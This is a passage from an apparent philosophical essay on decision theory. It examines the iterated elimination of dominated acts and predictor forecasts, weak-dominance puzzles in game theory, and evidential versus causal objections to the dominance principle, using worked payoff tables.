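Wedgwood prevents this by excluding some acts. He leaves out any that she is virtually certain never to choose, so that her many insane options don't lower the averages. He also leaves out every act that another dominates, even weakly, and credits Rachael Briggs and Brian Hedden with pointing out that he must. He considers this principled because a dominated act loses a direct comparison with its dominator wherever the benchmark lies. Once C is out of the 6-4-0 table, A is 1 above the benchmark in pA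 and B is 1 below it in pB, so A wins, as it does in paired elimination.

But Wedgwood tests for dominance only once, in the full table, and deletes no states. In a longer invented problem this changes the answer.

| | pA | pB | pC | pD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

B dominates C, so both procedures delete C. Paired elimination also deletes the column pC. A is then better than B in every remaining column, so B is deleted too, leaving A and D. Wedgwood keeps pC, where B is better than A, so he keeps B. The benchmarks for A, B and D are then 7/3 in pA, 7 in pB and 2 in pD. A exceeds its benchmark by about 0.7, D by 1 and B by 3, so his theory selects B, even though she is certain, if she chooses it, that A would have given her a better outcome.

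Wedgwood also sketches a second version that does repeat the exclusion. It treats the average of every subset of the remaining acts as a possible benchmark, excludes any act that is never best on any of them, and starts again with the acts that are left. This version still tests comparative value and keeps all the states, and B passes because it is best on the benchmark just calculated. To exclude B by dominance, Wedgwood would have to let the chooser dismiss pC on the ground that she will not do C. His other exclusion would also let her leave B out if she were already virtually certain that she would never choose it.

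No act is dominated in the Shell Game, and the first version of his theory recommends A, which is 2/3 above its benchmark, while B and C are about 27 and 53 below theirs. If the chooser is virtually certain that she will never choose A and leaves it out, the theory selects B, which is then 45 below its benchmark, while C is 90 below. The theory does not select C, Weirich's choice, in either case.

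## Why repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies is harder to justify, from 1989

Weak elimination can remove a strategy and later remove the only opposing strategy against which the first did worse. Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, gave a four-cell game in which this happens.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Up weakly dominates Down for Ann because both give her the same payoff against Left, and Up gives her a higher payoff against Right. Once Down is removed, Bob gets 1 from Left and 0 from Right, so Right is removed too, leaving Up and Left.

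### Caution and exclusion

Ann rejects Down because Bob might play Right. If she gives Right probability p, Up is worth 1 and Down is worth 1 − p, so Up is better if p is above zero and equally good if p is zero.

Bob rejects Right because he expects Ann to avoid Down. But if Ann can follow his reasoning, she concludes that he will play Left, so p, her probability that he plays Right, falls to zero. She then has no reason to reject Down, even though Bob's choice depended on her rejecting it.

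The conflict is general. In a finite game, a strategy is admissible exactly when it is a best response to some probabilities that give every combination of the opponents' strategies a positive weight. A player who rejects a strategy as inadmissible must therefore treat every combination as possible, but to go on to the next round she must exclude whatever the last round removed. Halpern and Pass (2018), in *A Logical Characterization of Iterated Admissibility*, quote a standard economics textbook from 1995, according to which the first requirement "clashes with the logic of iterated deletion". A single chooser who applies weak elimination to a predictor's forecasts faces the same conflict.

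Cubitt and Sugden (2009), in *The Reasoning-Based Expected Utility Procedure*, call the problem *undercutting*, in which a later deletion destroys the justification for an earlier one. Undercutting doesn't always occur. If we swap Bob's two payoffs within the top row and within the bottom row, Ann still rejects Down first, but Bob then rejects Left. Down is worse than Up against Right, so the second deletion confirms the first. Cubitt and Sugden reply that Ann needed her justification when she rejected Down, before she knew that Bob would play Right.

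Apt and Zvesper (2010), in *The Role of Monotonicity in the Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games*, identify a mathematical reason why the theorem that justifies strong elimination by common knowledge of rationality fails here. They call a standard of rational choice *monotonic* if a strategy that meets it when the opponents have few possible strategies still meets it when they have more. "Not strongly dominated by any strategy in the original game" is monotonic, because a strategy that strongly dominates another still does so after columns are removed. "Not weakly dominated" is not monotonic, since Down meets that standard if Left is Bob's only possible strategy but fails it if Right is also possible.

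Ann can play Down even when it is common knowledge that no one plays a weakly dominated strategy. Suppose she knows that Bob will play Left, while he doesn't know whether she will play Up or Down. Given what each of them knows, neither Down nor Left is weakly dominated, but iterated elimination removes Down in the first round.

### Common knowledge of admissibility

Samuelson asked what follows if admissibility is common knowledge. In his model, each player has a *choice set*, the strategies she may pick. She applies admissibility if this set contains exactly the strategies that are not weakly dominated, given what she thinks the other player may pick. The simplest way for both players to do this is to have what he calls a *consistent pair* of choice sets, in which each set contains exactly the strategies that are not weakly dominated given the other set.

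The four-cell game has no consistent pair:

1. If Bob's set contains Right, Ann's set contains only Up.
2. If Ann's set contains only Up, Bob's contains only Left.
3. If Bob's set contains only Left, Ann's contains both Up and Down, because they pay the same.
4. If Ann's set contains both, so does Bob's. His set now contains Right, which leads back to the first step.

Samuelson also considered players who are unsure which choice set the other has. Even with this uncertainty, assuming that admissibility is common knowledge leads to a contradiction in this game.

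Other games have more than one consistent pair. If Ann and Bob get 1 each for making the same choice and nothing otherwise, "both choose left" gives a consistent pair and so does "both choose right". Ann and Bob can't work out which pair they are in from common knowledge of admissibility. Samuelson also found games whose only consistent pair includes strategies that elimination removes. Elimination never brings a strategy back, even when the reason for removing it no longer holds, whereas a player who applies admissibility to her final knowledge has to readmit it.

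Samuelson's contradiction depends on requiring a choice set to contain *all* the undominated strategies. If Ann could leave Down out, the sets "Up" and "Left" would fit together. Samuelson considered and rejected this, because something other than admissibility would then have to explain why she leaves Down out. He is right that admissibility alone cannot explain it, but Ann may well have a further reason, since she is rarely completely certain that Bob will play Left.

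### One weak round followed by strong rounds

In 1990 the economists Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg proposed a more limited procedure, which removes all weakly dominated strategies once and then removes only strongly dominated ones. In Samuelson's game this is enough to reach Up and Left, because Right is strongly dominated after Down is removed.

Dekel and Fudenberg assumed that players are almost certain of one another's payoffs. Bob might have unusual payoffs that make Right attractive, so Ann always gives Right a small probability, which is enough to rule out Down. The strong rounds remain justified despite these small doubts. If a strategy does worse by a definite amount against everything that is at all likely, a remote possibility cannot make up the difference.

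A second weak round is different, as this invented game shows.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

Middle always gives Ann 1 less than Up, so we remove it first. Right then weakly dominates Left, because the two tie against Up and Right does better against Down. If we remove Left, Down beats Up by 3 to 2, and repeated weak elimination ends at Down and Right. The Dekel–Fudenberg procedure stops after removing Middle.

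Suppose that Bob gives Up a probability of 98%. Left and Right are worth the same to him if Ann plays Up, so his choice depends on how he divides the other 2% between Middle and Down. If he gives Middle 1.5% and Down 0.5%, Left is worth 1.975 to him and Right 1.965. He may reasonably divide it that way, because an Ann with unusual payoffs might have any reason for playing Middle. Removing Middle from the table ignores the possibility that she plays it, which is remote but no more remote than the possibility that she plays Down, the one that favours Right.

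Tilman Börgers reached the same procedure in 1994 without assuming that players are uncertain about payoffs. His players maximise expected utility and give every combination of the others' strategies a positive probability. Everyone is nearly certain that the others do so, nearly certain that the others are nearly certain of it, and so on. This near-certainty replaces the common knowledge that led to Samuelson's contradiction.

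Removing weakly dominated strategies repeatedly, rather than once, can make a large difference. Hammond (1991), in *Aspects of Rationalizable Behaviour*, discusses examples that Eric van Damme published in 1989, in which a player gains from having the option to burn money even though she never burns any. In a version with invented numbers, Ann and Bob each choose A or B. If both choose A, Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1. If both choose B, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 3. Otherwise they get nothing. Before they choose, Ann can publicly burn 1 unit of her own payoff.

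1. If Ann burns and then chooses B, she gets at most 0. She could expect 0.75 by not burning and choosing A with probability one quarter and B with probability three quarters. We therefore remove "burn, then B".
2. If Ann burns, she now chooses A, so any plan in which Bob answers burning with B is weakly dominated.
3. Burning and choosing A is now worth 2 to Ann for certain. "Don't burn, then B" pays at most 1, so it goes.
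4. If Ann doesn't burn, she now chooses A, so Bob should answer with A in that case as well.
5. Ann therefore keeps her money, chooses A and gets 3.

The Dekel–Fudenberg procedure stops after the first step and predicts very little. The longer argument fails if Bob thinks that Ann would never burn anything if her payoffs were ordinary. If she did burn something, he would suspect that her payoffs were unusual and would have no particular reason to expect A.

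Many economists found the longer argument implausible. Hammond defends its conclusion by arguing that players can read an early move as a sign of what someone plans to do later. His own "cautious" procedure removes strongly dominated strategies until none are left, removes weakly dominated strategies in a single round, and then starts again. It reaches the same result in the money-burning examples, but it also removes Down and then Right in Samuelson's game, so it is open to undercutting too.

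### Ranking hypotheses

Ann can avoid the conflict by treating Right as possible but giving it less weight than any positive probability. She can do this with a *lexicographic probability system*, which is an ordered list of probability distributions. The first is her main hypothesis, the second is her hypothesis in case the first is wrong, and so on. She compares strategies by their expected payoffs under the first hypothesis, and uses the next one only to break ties.

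In Samuelson's game, suppose the chooser's first hypothesis is that Bob plays Left and her second is that he plays Right. Up and Down are equally good for her if he plays Left, but Up is better if he plays Right, so she plays Up. Bob's first hypothesis is that she plays Up, and he plays Left. Both have taken every strategy into account, and each treats the other's irrational strategy as infinitely less likely than the rational one.

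Adam Brandenburger applied such lists to this problem in 1992. He required only that, under each player's *first* hypothesis, the others are rational and hold first hypotheses of the same kind, and so on. This justifies the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure but no further elimination. In the game with Middle, Bob's first hypothesis can be Up, his second Middle and his third Down, in which case he plays Left.

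In *Admissibility in Games*, Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008) derived further rounds of elimination from a stronger condition. A player *assumes* something if she considers every way it could be true infinitely more likely than any way it could be false. So if Bob assumes that Ann is rational, he must consider every strategy that might be rational for her infinitely more likely than any strategy that could not be.

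Whether this puts Down ahead of Middle depends on which beliefs Bob thinks Ann might have. If he considers only the possibility that she expects Left, her only rational strategy is Up. Middle and Down are then both irrational, so he can rank them in either order. If he puts Middle first, he can play Left, which makes her expectation correct. Both players are then rational, each assumes the other is rational, and the same holds at every higher level of assumption, yet they play Up and Left.

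If Bob also allows that Ann might expect Right, he must then rank Down ahead of Middle, because Down is rational for her if she expects Right, while Middle is not rational under any beliefs. He therefore plays Right. If Ann assumes all this about him, she plays Down, as repeated elimination predicts.

Brandenburger and colleagues call a model *complete* if it contains every possible list of hypotheses that leaves nothing out, and at least one list that leaves something out. They require the second kind because if Ann considers everything possible, she should also consider it possible that Bob doesn't. In a complete model, rational players with *m* levels of assumed rationality play exactly the strategies that survive *m* + 1 rounds of weak elimination. In our example, two levels give the three rounds that lead to Down and Right.

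An incomplete model may be more realistic, because players who share a history or a culture may have good reason to rule out some beliefs. Brandenburger and colleagues show that such players choose from a *self-admissible set*, in which each strategy is admissible both in the whole game and against the other player's part of the set. (A further condition covers strategies that are equivalent to mixtures.) Our example has three of these sets: Up and Left, Up with either of Bob's strategies, and Down and Right. Repeated elimination therefore requires players who are rational, have high regard for each other's rationality, and also rule out no belief that the other might have.

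Assumption is odd because, unlike ordinary certainty, it does not extend to everything that follows from what is assumed. Suppose Ann's first hypothesis is that state 1 obtains, and her second gives states 2 and 3 equal probabilities. She assumes "state 1", but not the weaker claim "state 1 or 2", because state 2 is no more likely than state 3. Brandenburger and colleagues accept this consequence. They argue that if Ann has to consult her second hypothesis to take state 2 seriously, she should take state 3 seriously as well.

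They also proved that the levels cannot always continue forever. To assume an event, Ann must be able to draw a line in her list with every hypothesis above it entirely inside the event and every hypothesis below it entirely outside. "Bob is rational", "Bob is rational and assumes that Ann is", and so on, are increasingly narrow events. In the complete models they construct, each event is so much narrower than the last that Ann must draw a new line nearer the top. Her list is finite, so eventually she cannot draw another. Their theorem covers every complete model that is also *continuous* (roughly, similar types of player have similar lists), provided that at least two of Ann's strategies really differ.

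The impossibility matters little for any one finite game, because elimination stops after some number of rounds and that many levels of reasoning are enough. But the number varies from game to game, so in these models no single condition on the players' reasoning yields repeated elimination in every game. Keisler and Lee (2011), in *Common Assumption of Rationality*, later found complete models in which all the levels hold together, and showed that players in them choose only strategies that survive every round. They also report that every such model has the same types and beliefs as some continuous one. So the impossibility seems to depend much more on which types a model counts as similar than on what the players believe.

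### Different beliefs at different levels

Halpern and Pass gave a characterization that uses ordinary probabilities. Theirs is a hierarchy of conditions on a player:

- At level 1, she makes a best choice and gives a positive probability to everything the others might do.
- At level 2, she makes a best choice, is certain that the others are at level 1, and gives a positive probability to every combination of strategies that players at level 1 might choose.
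- Each further level refers to the one below it in the same way.

Halpern and Pass show that a strategy survives *k* rounds of weak elimination exactly when a player could choose it at each level up to *k*. She need not be at all those levels at once, and usually she cannot be, because whenever the first round removes any strategies, level 1 requires her to give some probability to strategies that level 2 requires her to exclude. They resolve this conflict between caution and exclusion by having her meet each requirement in a different possible situation.

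This has technical advantages over the lexicographic account. It does not require a complete model, which must have uncountably many states, because a finite number is always enough. Halpern and Pass also give a stronger version, in which a player takes seriously all the *beliefs* and strategies of the others that are consistent with the level below. All she knows about them is that they are rational to that degree. This version gives the same strategies and explains why complete models seemed necessary, because they are a natural setting for all those beliefs.

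It is less clear that the account would satisfy someone deciding what to do. In Samuelson's game, Ann plays Up at level 1, and Bob plays Left at level 2 because he is certain of Up. At level 3, Ann is certain of Left, so Down is as good as Up for her. Halpern and Pass still exclude Down, but only because she could not have chosen it at level 1, given beliefs she no longer has. We have to apply the same restriction to Bob at level 4. Taken literally, the definition makes him give Down some probability because Ann might play it at level 3, and this restarts Samuelson's cycle.

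In 2019, Halpern and Pass accepted that their earlier account had not answered Samuelson's worry, because players at higher levels disregard the strategies that justified their choices at lower levels. One new version of their account uses lexicographic probabilities, and another uses ordinary probabilities but replaces certainty with approximate belief.

### Procedures that avoid undercutting

Cubitt and Sugden keep ordinary probabilities and change the procedure. They think an elimination procedure should follow steps of reasoning the players could go through themselves. Drawing valid inferences from the same premises in a different order should not lead to inconsistent conclusions, as it does with weak elimination.

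Cubitt and Sugden attribute the problem to weak elimination having only two categories, "deleted" and "not yet deleted". It requires players to give every strategy in the second category a positive probability, even though some may be deleted later. Cubitt and Sugden add a third category. A player *deletes* a strategy if it is best under none of the probabilities still allowed, and *accumulates* it if it is best under all of them. Deleted strategies must have zero probability and accumulated ones must have a positive probability. A strategy that is neither deleted nor accumulated can have any probability.

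In their example, which I relabel here only in its rows and columns, the procedure takes four stages.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

1. Left is best for Bob whatever he believes, and Right never is. He accumulates Left and deletes Right.
2. With Right gone and some weight on Left, Up is always best for Ann and Down never is. She accumulates Up and deletes Down.
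3. With Down gone, Centre always pays Bob as much as Left, so he accumulates it.
4. Ann must now give Centre a positive probability, which makes Up better than Middle. She deletes Middle.

If we instead remove every weakly dominated strategy at each round, we remove Centre immediately, because it does worse than Left against Down. We remove Down next, and then there is no longer any reason to have removed Centre. Middle then survives, because it differs from Up only against Centre and Right.

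Cubitt and Sugden's procedure never has to reverse a deletion or an accumulation. As the players learn more, fewer probabilities remain allowed. A strategy that was best under all the allowed probabilities is still best under all those that remain, and a strategy that was best under none of them still isn't best under any. The order of the steps therefore doesn't affect the final result. The procedure also deletes everything that repeated strong elimination deletes, and sometimes more.

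The drawback is that the procedure often leaves questions open. In Samuelson's four-cell game, it accumulates Up and then stops. Ann cannot delete Down without establishing that Bob might play Right, and Bob cannot decide between Left and Right without knowing how likely Down is. Stopping there is sensible if Ann has no other reason for caution. Someone who thinks she should always allow for a mistake by Bob will want her to reject Down anyway.

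Robert Stalnaker proposed a different change in 1994, which John Hillas and Dov Samet developed in 2020. They remove *combinations* of strategies instead of whole strategies. A combination goes if one of the players would have done better in it with some alternative, and that alternative is at least as good as her actual strategy in every remaining combination that contains that strategy. In Samuelson's game:

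1. Down and Right goes, because Ann would have got 1 instead of 0 from Up, and Up is never worse than Down. Down and Left stays, because Up would have paid her the same.
2. Right now occurs only together with Up, where Left would have given Bob 1 instead of 0. Up and Right goes.
3. Bob plays Left in both remaining combinations, and Ann may play either strategy. Nothing more goes, since Right would be better for Bob against Down but worse against Up.

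Hillas and Samet prove that the order of removal makes no difference. They also prove that the surviving combinations are exactly those that can occur when it is common knowledge that nobody plays a strategy that is weakly dominated given what she knows. This does not contradict Samuelson because they do not adopt his requirement about choice sets, so Ann need not regard Right as possible just because it would be undominated for someone in Bob's position.

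In the earlier game with Middle, their procedure removes both combinations that contain Middle, and then Down with Left. Up with Left, Up with Right, and Down with Right remain. No procedure that deletes whole rows and columns could produce this result, since both players still have two possible strategies and only one pairing of them is excluded.

Hillas and Samet's result concerns knowledge, and nobody can know something false. If Bob were going to play Right, Ann could not know that he would play Left. She would have to consider Right possible, so Down would be weakly dominated for her. If she could instead be wrongly certain that he would play Left, she might play Down against Right, the first combination that the procedure removes.

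## Objections to the dominance principle itself, from 2007

Paired elimination begins by rejecting a dominated act. If a rational person may sometimes choose such an act, the procedure fails at its first step. Knowing that she is rational would then give the chooser no reason to rule out that the predictor foresaw that act.

### The evidential case for a dominated act

In the table below, a chooser who was certain of her own rationality and of the predictor settled on A after two removals.

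| | pA | pB | pC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 8 |

An evidential decision theorist who trusts the predictor completely expects 6 from A, 2 from B and 8 from C, so she takes C. Suppose instead that the predictor is right with probability *r* whichever act she does, and that its errors are split equally between the other two forecasts. Then she expects 2 + 4*r* from A, 6.5 − 4.5*r* from B and 1 + 7*r* from C, so she still takes C whenever *r* is above 11/23, or about 48%.

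She agrees that B is better than C in every column, but she thinks comparing C's 8 with B's 9 is a mistake. She could get 9 only by doing B when the predictor had foreseen C. If she does B, the predictor has probably foreseen B, in which case she gets 2. Since she keeps C, she has no reason to delete pC either, so the elimination stops before the second round.

Causal decision theorists reply that the forecast is already fixed, and B is better whatever it was. Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, illustrates this with a game-show contestant who is playing for Oliver, a poor orphan, and cares only about his welfare. She must choose between boxes L and M. If the predictor foresaw L, L holds $100 and M holds $110. If it foresaw M, L is empty and M holds $10. The predictor is 90% reliable, so L has an evidential value of $90 and M of $20. Oliver can see into both boxes and begs her to take M, as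 he would whatever he saw. An evidential decision theorist takes L anyway. If Oliver told her what was in the boxes, she would take M, which she now values at only $20. She would therefore let the producers take $60 of Oliver's money to avoid hearing this accurate information, because L would still be worth $30 to her.

The same complaint applies to C, because someone who had seen the forecast would never advise it. They would advise A if the forecast was A or B, and B if the forecast was C.

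Evidential decision theorists can point out that people who take C usually end up with more. Causal decision theorists answer that these people face better columns. Spencer and Wells make this point about Newcomb's problem, in which people who take one box nearly always choose in a room that contains over a million dollars. They do well because the money is there, and they would have done better by taking both boxes.

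Some evidential decision theorists deny that their rule favours such acts. They argue that the chooser can notice which way she is leaning before she decides. If this "tickle" already gives her all the evidence about the forecast that her act would give, the evidential and causal values of her acts agree, and she rejects C. In *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow accepts that this can happen but denies that it always does, because the chooser may be unable to observe her own leanings, may not know how they will settle her choice, or may choose without reflecting.

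In 2021 Timothy Luke Williamson judged the debate a standoff. Podgorski likewise calls the dispute unsettled in *Tournament Decision Theory*, although he reports that most decision theorists now favour taking both boxes.

### Counterexamples from defenders of two-boxing

Spencer and Wells also favour taking both boxes, but they reject the dominance principle usually used to support that choice. In one of their counterexamples, a firefighter calculates the causal expected utility of entering a building by each of three doors, then loses her notes. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that the others scored 0 and 10, but not which was which. She should use the middle door even if, without her realising it, the right-hand door dominates the other two. The case shows that dominance must be recognisable to matter, but it is not an objection to relying on dominance when the chooser can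 recognise it from a small table.

Their other counterexample, the Semi-Frustrater, involves no such ignorance. A chooser presses a white or a black button with either hand and receives the contents of the matching box. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expected her not to choose and left the other empty. Pressing with the right hand earns her an extra $5.

| | Foresaw white | Foresaw black |
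|---|---|---|
| White, right hand | 5 | 105 |
| White, left hand | 0 | 100 |
| Black, right hand | 105 | 5 |
| Black, left hand | 100 | 0 |

For each button, using her right hand pays $5 more than using her left in both columns. But the predictor scanned only half of her brain, so it is 90% reliable about right-handed presses and 50% reliable about left-handed ones. She can therefore expect $15 if she uses her right hand and $50 if she uses her left. Spencer and Wells conclude that she is rationally required to use her left hand, but may press either button with it.

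They deny that this repeats the evidential argument for taking one box. Everybody in the Semi-Frustrater chooses in a room containing the same amount of money, so a better room cannot explain why left-handers end up richer.

In this example the predictor predicts which button the chooser will press but not which hand she will use, so removing the left-handed acts doesn't remove any columns from the table. A chooser who uses dominance is left with two right-handed acts, each of which looks worse than the other once she has chosen it. If Spencer and Wells are right, the first round removes both acts she should have considered.

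Their explanation is that a quantity can guide a choice only if the chooser has *stable access* to it. She has stable access if she can know of some act that it maximises the quantity, and could still know this on the supposition that she chooses that act. The chooser in the Semi-Frustrater lacks stable access to causal expected utility. If she supposes that she will press white with her right hand, for example, she expects the money to be in the black box. Spencer and Wells hold that differences in causal expected utility, including those that dominance guarantees, are therefore irrelevant to what she should do.

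They apply the same condition to *actual value*, the payoff an act would in fact bring. If the chooser has stable access to the fact that one act has the highest actual value, she must choose it. In Newcomb's problem, she knows that taking both boxes would bring $1,000 more than taking one, even though she doesn't know whether taking both would bring $1,000 or $1,001,000. She would still know this if she chose both, so she should take both.

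An evidential decision theorist who wants to resist this argument has to deny that the objectively best act is the one with the highest actual value. Arif Ahmed suggested to Spencer and Wells that the best act might instead be the one the chooser would value most if she knew everything that her acts give her no evidence about. They reply with another case, the Frustrater, in which she can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If a predictor foresaw that she would take one of the boxes, it put $100 in the other. If it foresaw that she would take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. Suppose that box A in fact holds $100. On Ahmed's suggestion, the envelope is objectively best, because her acts are evidence about what the boxes contain. But it seems plain that the best thing she could do is take box A.

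This argument protects an act that beats *every* alternative, as taking both boxes does. In the 6-4-0 table B beats only C, so the argument does not justify removing C. Their rule about causal expected utility excludes C only if the chooser already thinks pC improbable. If she gives pC a probability below 2/11, A has the highest causal expected utility and would still have it if she chose A, so she must choose A. If she gives pC a higher probability, B has the highest causal expected utility, but A's would be higher than B's if she chose B. She then lacks stable access, and the rule does not exclude any of the three acts. Paired elimination instead excludes C first and uses that to show that pC is improbable.

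When causal expected utility cannot guide the chooser, Spencer and Wells favour maximising the "most causally fine-grained" expected value she can stably access. If that is evidential value in this table, she would take C.

### Good news about what an act improves

Gallow's first paper replaces the causal rule altogether. He distinguishes two kinds of news that an act can bring. It may show that the chooser's circumstances are good, which she should ignore, or it may show that the act makes things better than an alternative would, which she should count. For any two acts, Gallow uses the conditional utilities from the ratifiability test to calculate

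N(A, B) = [U(A given A) − U(B given A)] − [U(B given B) − U(A given B)].

If this is positive, she has a reason of that strength to prefer A to B. With three or more acts, these reasons may form a cycle, with reasons to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Gallow tells her to accept the reasons from strongest to weakest, discarding any that would complete a cycle with the stronger ones.

He applies this to his own version of the Semi-Frustrator, in which the predictor is infallible about left-handed pointing and no better than chance about right-handed pointing. Using the right hand costs a small sum, here $5. The left hand therefore dominates the right for each box, but the comparisons are:

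- black with the right hand over white with the left, by 90
- white with the left hand over white with the right, by 10
- white with the right hand over black with the left, by 90
- black with the left hand over black with the right, by 10

The four reasons form a cycle. She keeps the two strong ones and must discard one of the two weak ones, which come from dominance. Which one she discards determines which of the two right-handed acts ranks highest. Gallow regards both acts as permissible, although both are dominated.

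He admits that dominance always gives a reason against an act. But if she takes the dominating act instead, she will be certain that some other act would have done more good, so the same objection applies to every option. He compares this to being offered as many days in heaven as she names. Any number she names is worse than a larger one, but she may still name one.

His theory also prefers a dominated act in the much less exotic 6-4-0 table. With an infallible predictor:

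- A over B: (6 − 4) − (2 − 4) = 4
- C over A: (8 − 0) − (6 − 2) = 4
- B over C: (2 − 0) − (8 − 9) = 3

The reason that comes from dominance is again the weakest, so she discards it and ranks C first, A second and B last. The evidential ranking also puts C first, but for a different reason. She puts C first because, if she chooses C, it does much better than A would.

Gallow's defence of the Semi-Frustrator verdict doesn't apply to this case. If she chooses A, neither B nor C would have done more good, so she has an option that isn't open to the objection against C. Gallow is willing to rank such an act below others, and in a version of the Shell Game he ranks the only ratifiable act last. But no act in that game is dominated, so a causal decision theorist who agrees with him about it can still object to C here.

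### Whether the smaller table is the same decision

Paired elimination also assumes that an act that is right in the smaller table is right in the original one. This assumption resembles the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that adding an irrelevant option cannot make an impermissible choice permissible. For example, a diner who prefers steak to chicken should not switch to chicken on hearing that there is also fish.

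Gallow shows that causal decision theory seems to violate this principle. A predictor with 80% reliability has filled three boxes. If it predicted A, it put $100 in B and a bill for $100 in C. If it predicted B, the money is in C and the bill in A. If it predicted C, the money is in A and the bill in B. When C is unavailable, B is worth $70 more than A, however likely the chooser thinks she is to take A. Likewise, C is better than B when A is unavailable, and A is better than C when B is unavailable. So any box that is permissible when all three are available is impermissible in one of the two-box choices.

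Gallow answers that the choice between A and B is not a part, or *subdecision*, of the choice among all three. Once C is available, the chooser has a new reason to prefer A to B, because A beats C and C beats B. He proposes that a smaller decision counts as a subdecision only if the extra options do not form a cycle of pairwise preferences with the original ones. Under this condition, the independence principle does not apply to the three boxes, so nobody violates it there.

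By this test, the A-and-B table left by paired elimination is not a subdecision of the 6-4-0 table, because Gallow's own pairwise preferences form a cycle, with A over B, B over C, and C over A. This result depends on his preference for C over A. An orthodox causal decision theorist would say that the choice between A and C depends on the chooser's starting probabilities, since each does better than the other when it is the act predicted. If she ends up preferring A to C, there is no cycle, and the A-and-B table counts as a subdecision.

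The chooser can also avoid the question by leaving C on the menu. Once she gives pC zero weight, A beats both B and C in the two remaining columns, so she does not have to pretend that C is unavailable. Gallow's discussion supports this description. He considers making the identity of a decision depend on the probabilities of the states, but rejects this because those probabilities change as a person deliberates, so she could end up facing a different decision just by thinking. By the same reasoning, a chooser who has dismissed pC still faces the decision she started with.

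Objections about changed menus are more serious for the version of paired elimination that Spohn, Levi and Gaifman could accept, in which the chooser finishes one decision before beginning the next. In the Frustrater, the causal rule never recommends the envelope, because the two boxes hold $100 between them and at least one must have an expected utility of $50 or more. Spencer and Wells note that the causal rule does recommend the envelope if she first decides whether to give it up and only then chooses a box. They conclude that this is a different decision problem.

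Gallow's box example shows that a sequence of choices can also go badly when each choice is right by causal standards. Suppose the chooser names a box, and an assistant then offers to switch it for the next one in the ring for $60, with the third box no longer available. The switch is worth $70 to her, so she pays. But she could have named that box at the start for free, and over many repetitions she loses an average of $60. Gallow compares this to a tragedy of the commons among her successive selves, none of whom can bind the others.

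Starting with equal probabilities for all acts causes a separate problem, because splitting one act into several equivalent ones can change which choice is favoured. Gallow describes a traveller whose fairy godmother has left cake in whichever city she predicted he would visit. Her predictions are fairly reliable, but she tends to guess Damascus. With one road to each city, equal probabilities favour Damascus. With five equally good roads to Aleppo, they favour Aleppo. The same problem arises in the 6-4-0 table. Equal probabilities for the three acts favour B, but splitting A into four equivalent acts lowers the probability of pC to 1/6, which is below 2/11, so A is favoured instead. Paired elimination gives A in both cases, because it bases the weight of pC on the chooser's rationality instead of the number of acts.

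### Tournaments between acts

Podgorski thinks the independence principle has exceptions, but he considers some violations much worse than others. In his variant of Death in Damascus, the traveller would rather die in Aleppo, among friends, than in Damascus. She can also go to Babylon, where Death's crueller brother will torture and kill her. If Death predicted that she would go to Babylon, he leaves her to his brother and goes to Aleppo.

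| | Foresaw Aleppo | Foresaw Damascus | Foresaw Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 100 | 1100 | 100 |
| Damascus | 1000 | 0 | 1000 |
| Babylon | −500 | −500 | −500 |

Podgorski thinks that without Babylon, the chooser should stay in Aleppo. If she stays, she expects to do 900 worse than she could have done, and if she goes to Damascus, 1,100 worse. But suppose a theory scores each act by adding up its row. Over the first two columns, Aleppo totals 1,200 and Damascus 1,000, so the theory requires Aleppo. With Babylon's column included, the totals are 1,300 and 2,000, so the theory requires Damascus and forbids Aleppo, even though Babylon is a hopeless option.

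Paired elimination handles this case well because it removes Babylon and the forecast of Babylon together, which restores the original two-city problem. In the 6-4-0 table, however, it can appear to have the fault Podgorski describes. A chooser who gives each forecast a probability of one third should take B while C is present, but A after C and pC are eliminated. The defence is again that a chooser who is sure of her own rationality and of the predictor should not have given pC a probability of one third even while C was present.

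Podgorski's own proposal compares acts in pairs, using the same margins as Gallow, and treats the comparisons as matches in a tournament whose overall results determine the choice. In the 6-4-0 table, each act wins one match and loses one. The dominated act stays in contention whether we count the wins, which leaves a three-way tie, or rank them by size, which puts C first.

### If the forecast would have changed with the act

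All the causal reasoning so far assumes that the forecast would have been the same had the chooser acted differently. Spencer and Wells define causal expected utility with conditionals that hold the forecast fixed in this way. On this assumption, someone who does C in pC would have received 9 by doing B. If the forecast would have been different had she chosen differently, she would have received 2, and comparing payoffs within one column no longer shows which act is better.

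Halpern and Pass study this possibility in games between *translucent* players, each of whom thinks that the other might detect a change of strategy and respond to it. For such players they replace strong dominance with *minimax dominance*. One strategy minimax dominates another if its worst payoff is higher than the other's best. Consider one player's payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
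|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Defecting strongly dominates cooperating, but minimax dominance removes neither act, because the worst payoff from defecting (1) is lower than the best from cooperating (3). Suppose she expects both players to cooperate, but thinks that if she switched to defecting, the other player would notice with probability *t* and defect too. Her expected payoff from switching is 4(1 − *t*) + *t*, or 4 − 3*t*. Cooperating gives her 3, so it is at least as good when *t* is at least 1/3.

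The rule removes nothing from the 6-4-0 table either, but it can still take several rounds in other tables, as in this invented one:

| | pA | pB | pC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

C yields at most 1 and A yields at least 2, which eliminates C and the column pC. In the remaining columns, B yields at most 3 and A at least 4, which eliminates B too. An evidential decision theorist can accept both steps, because an act's average payoff lies between its worst and best payoffs whatever the chooser believes about the forecasts.

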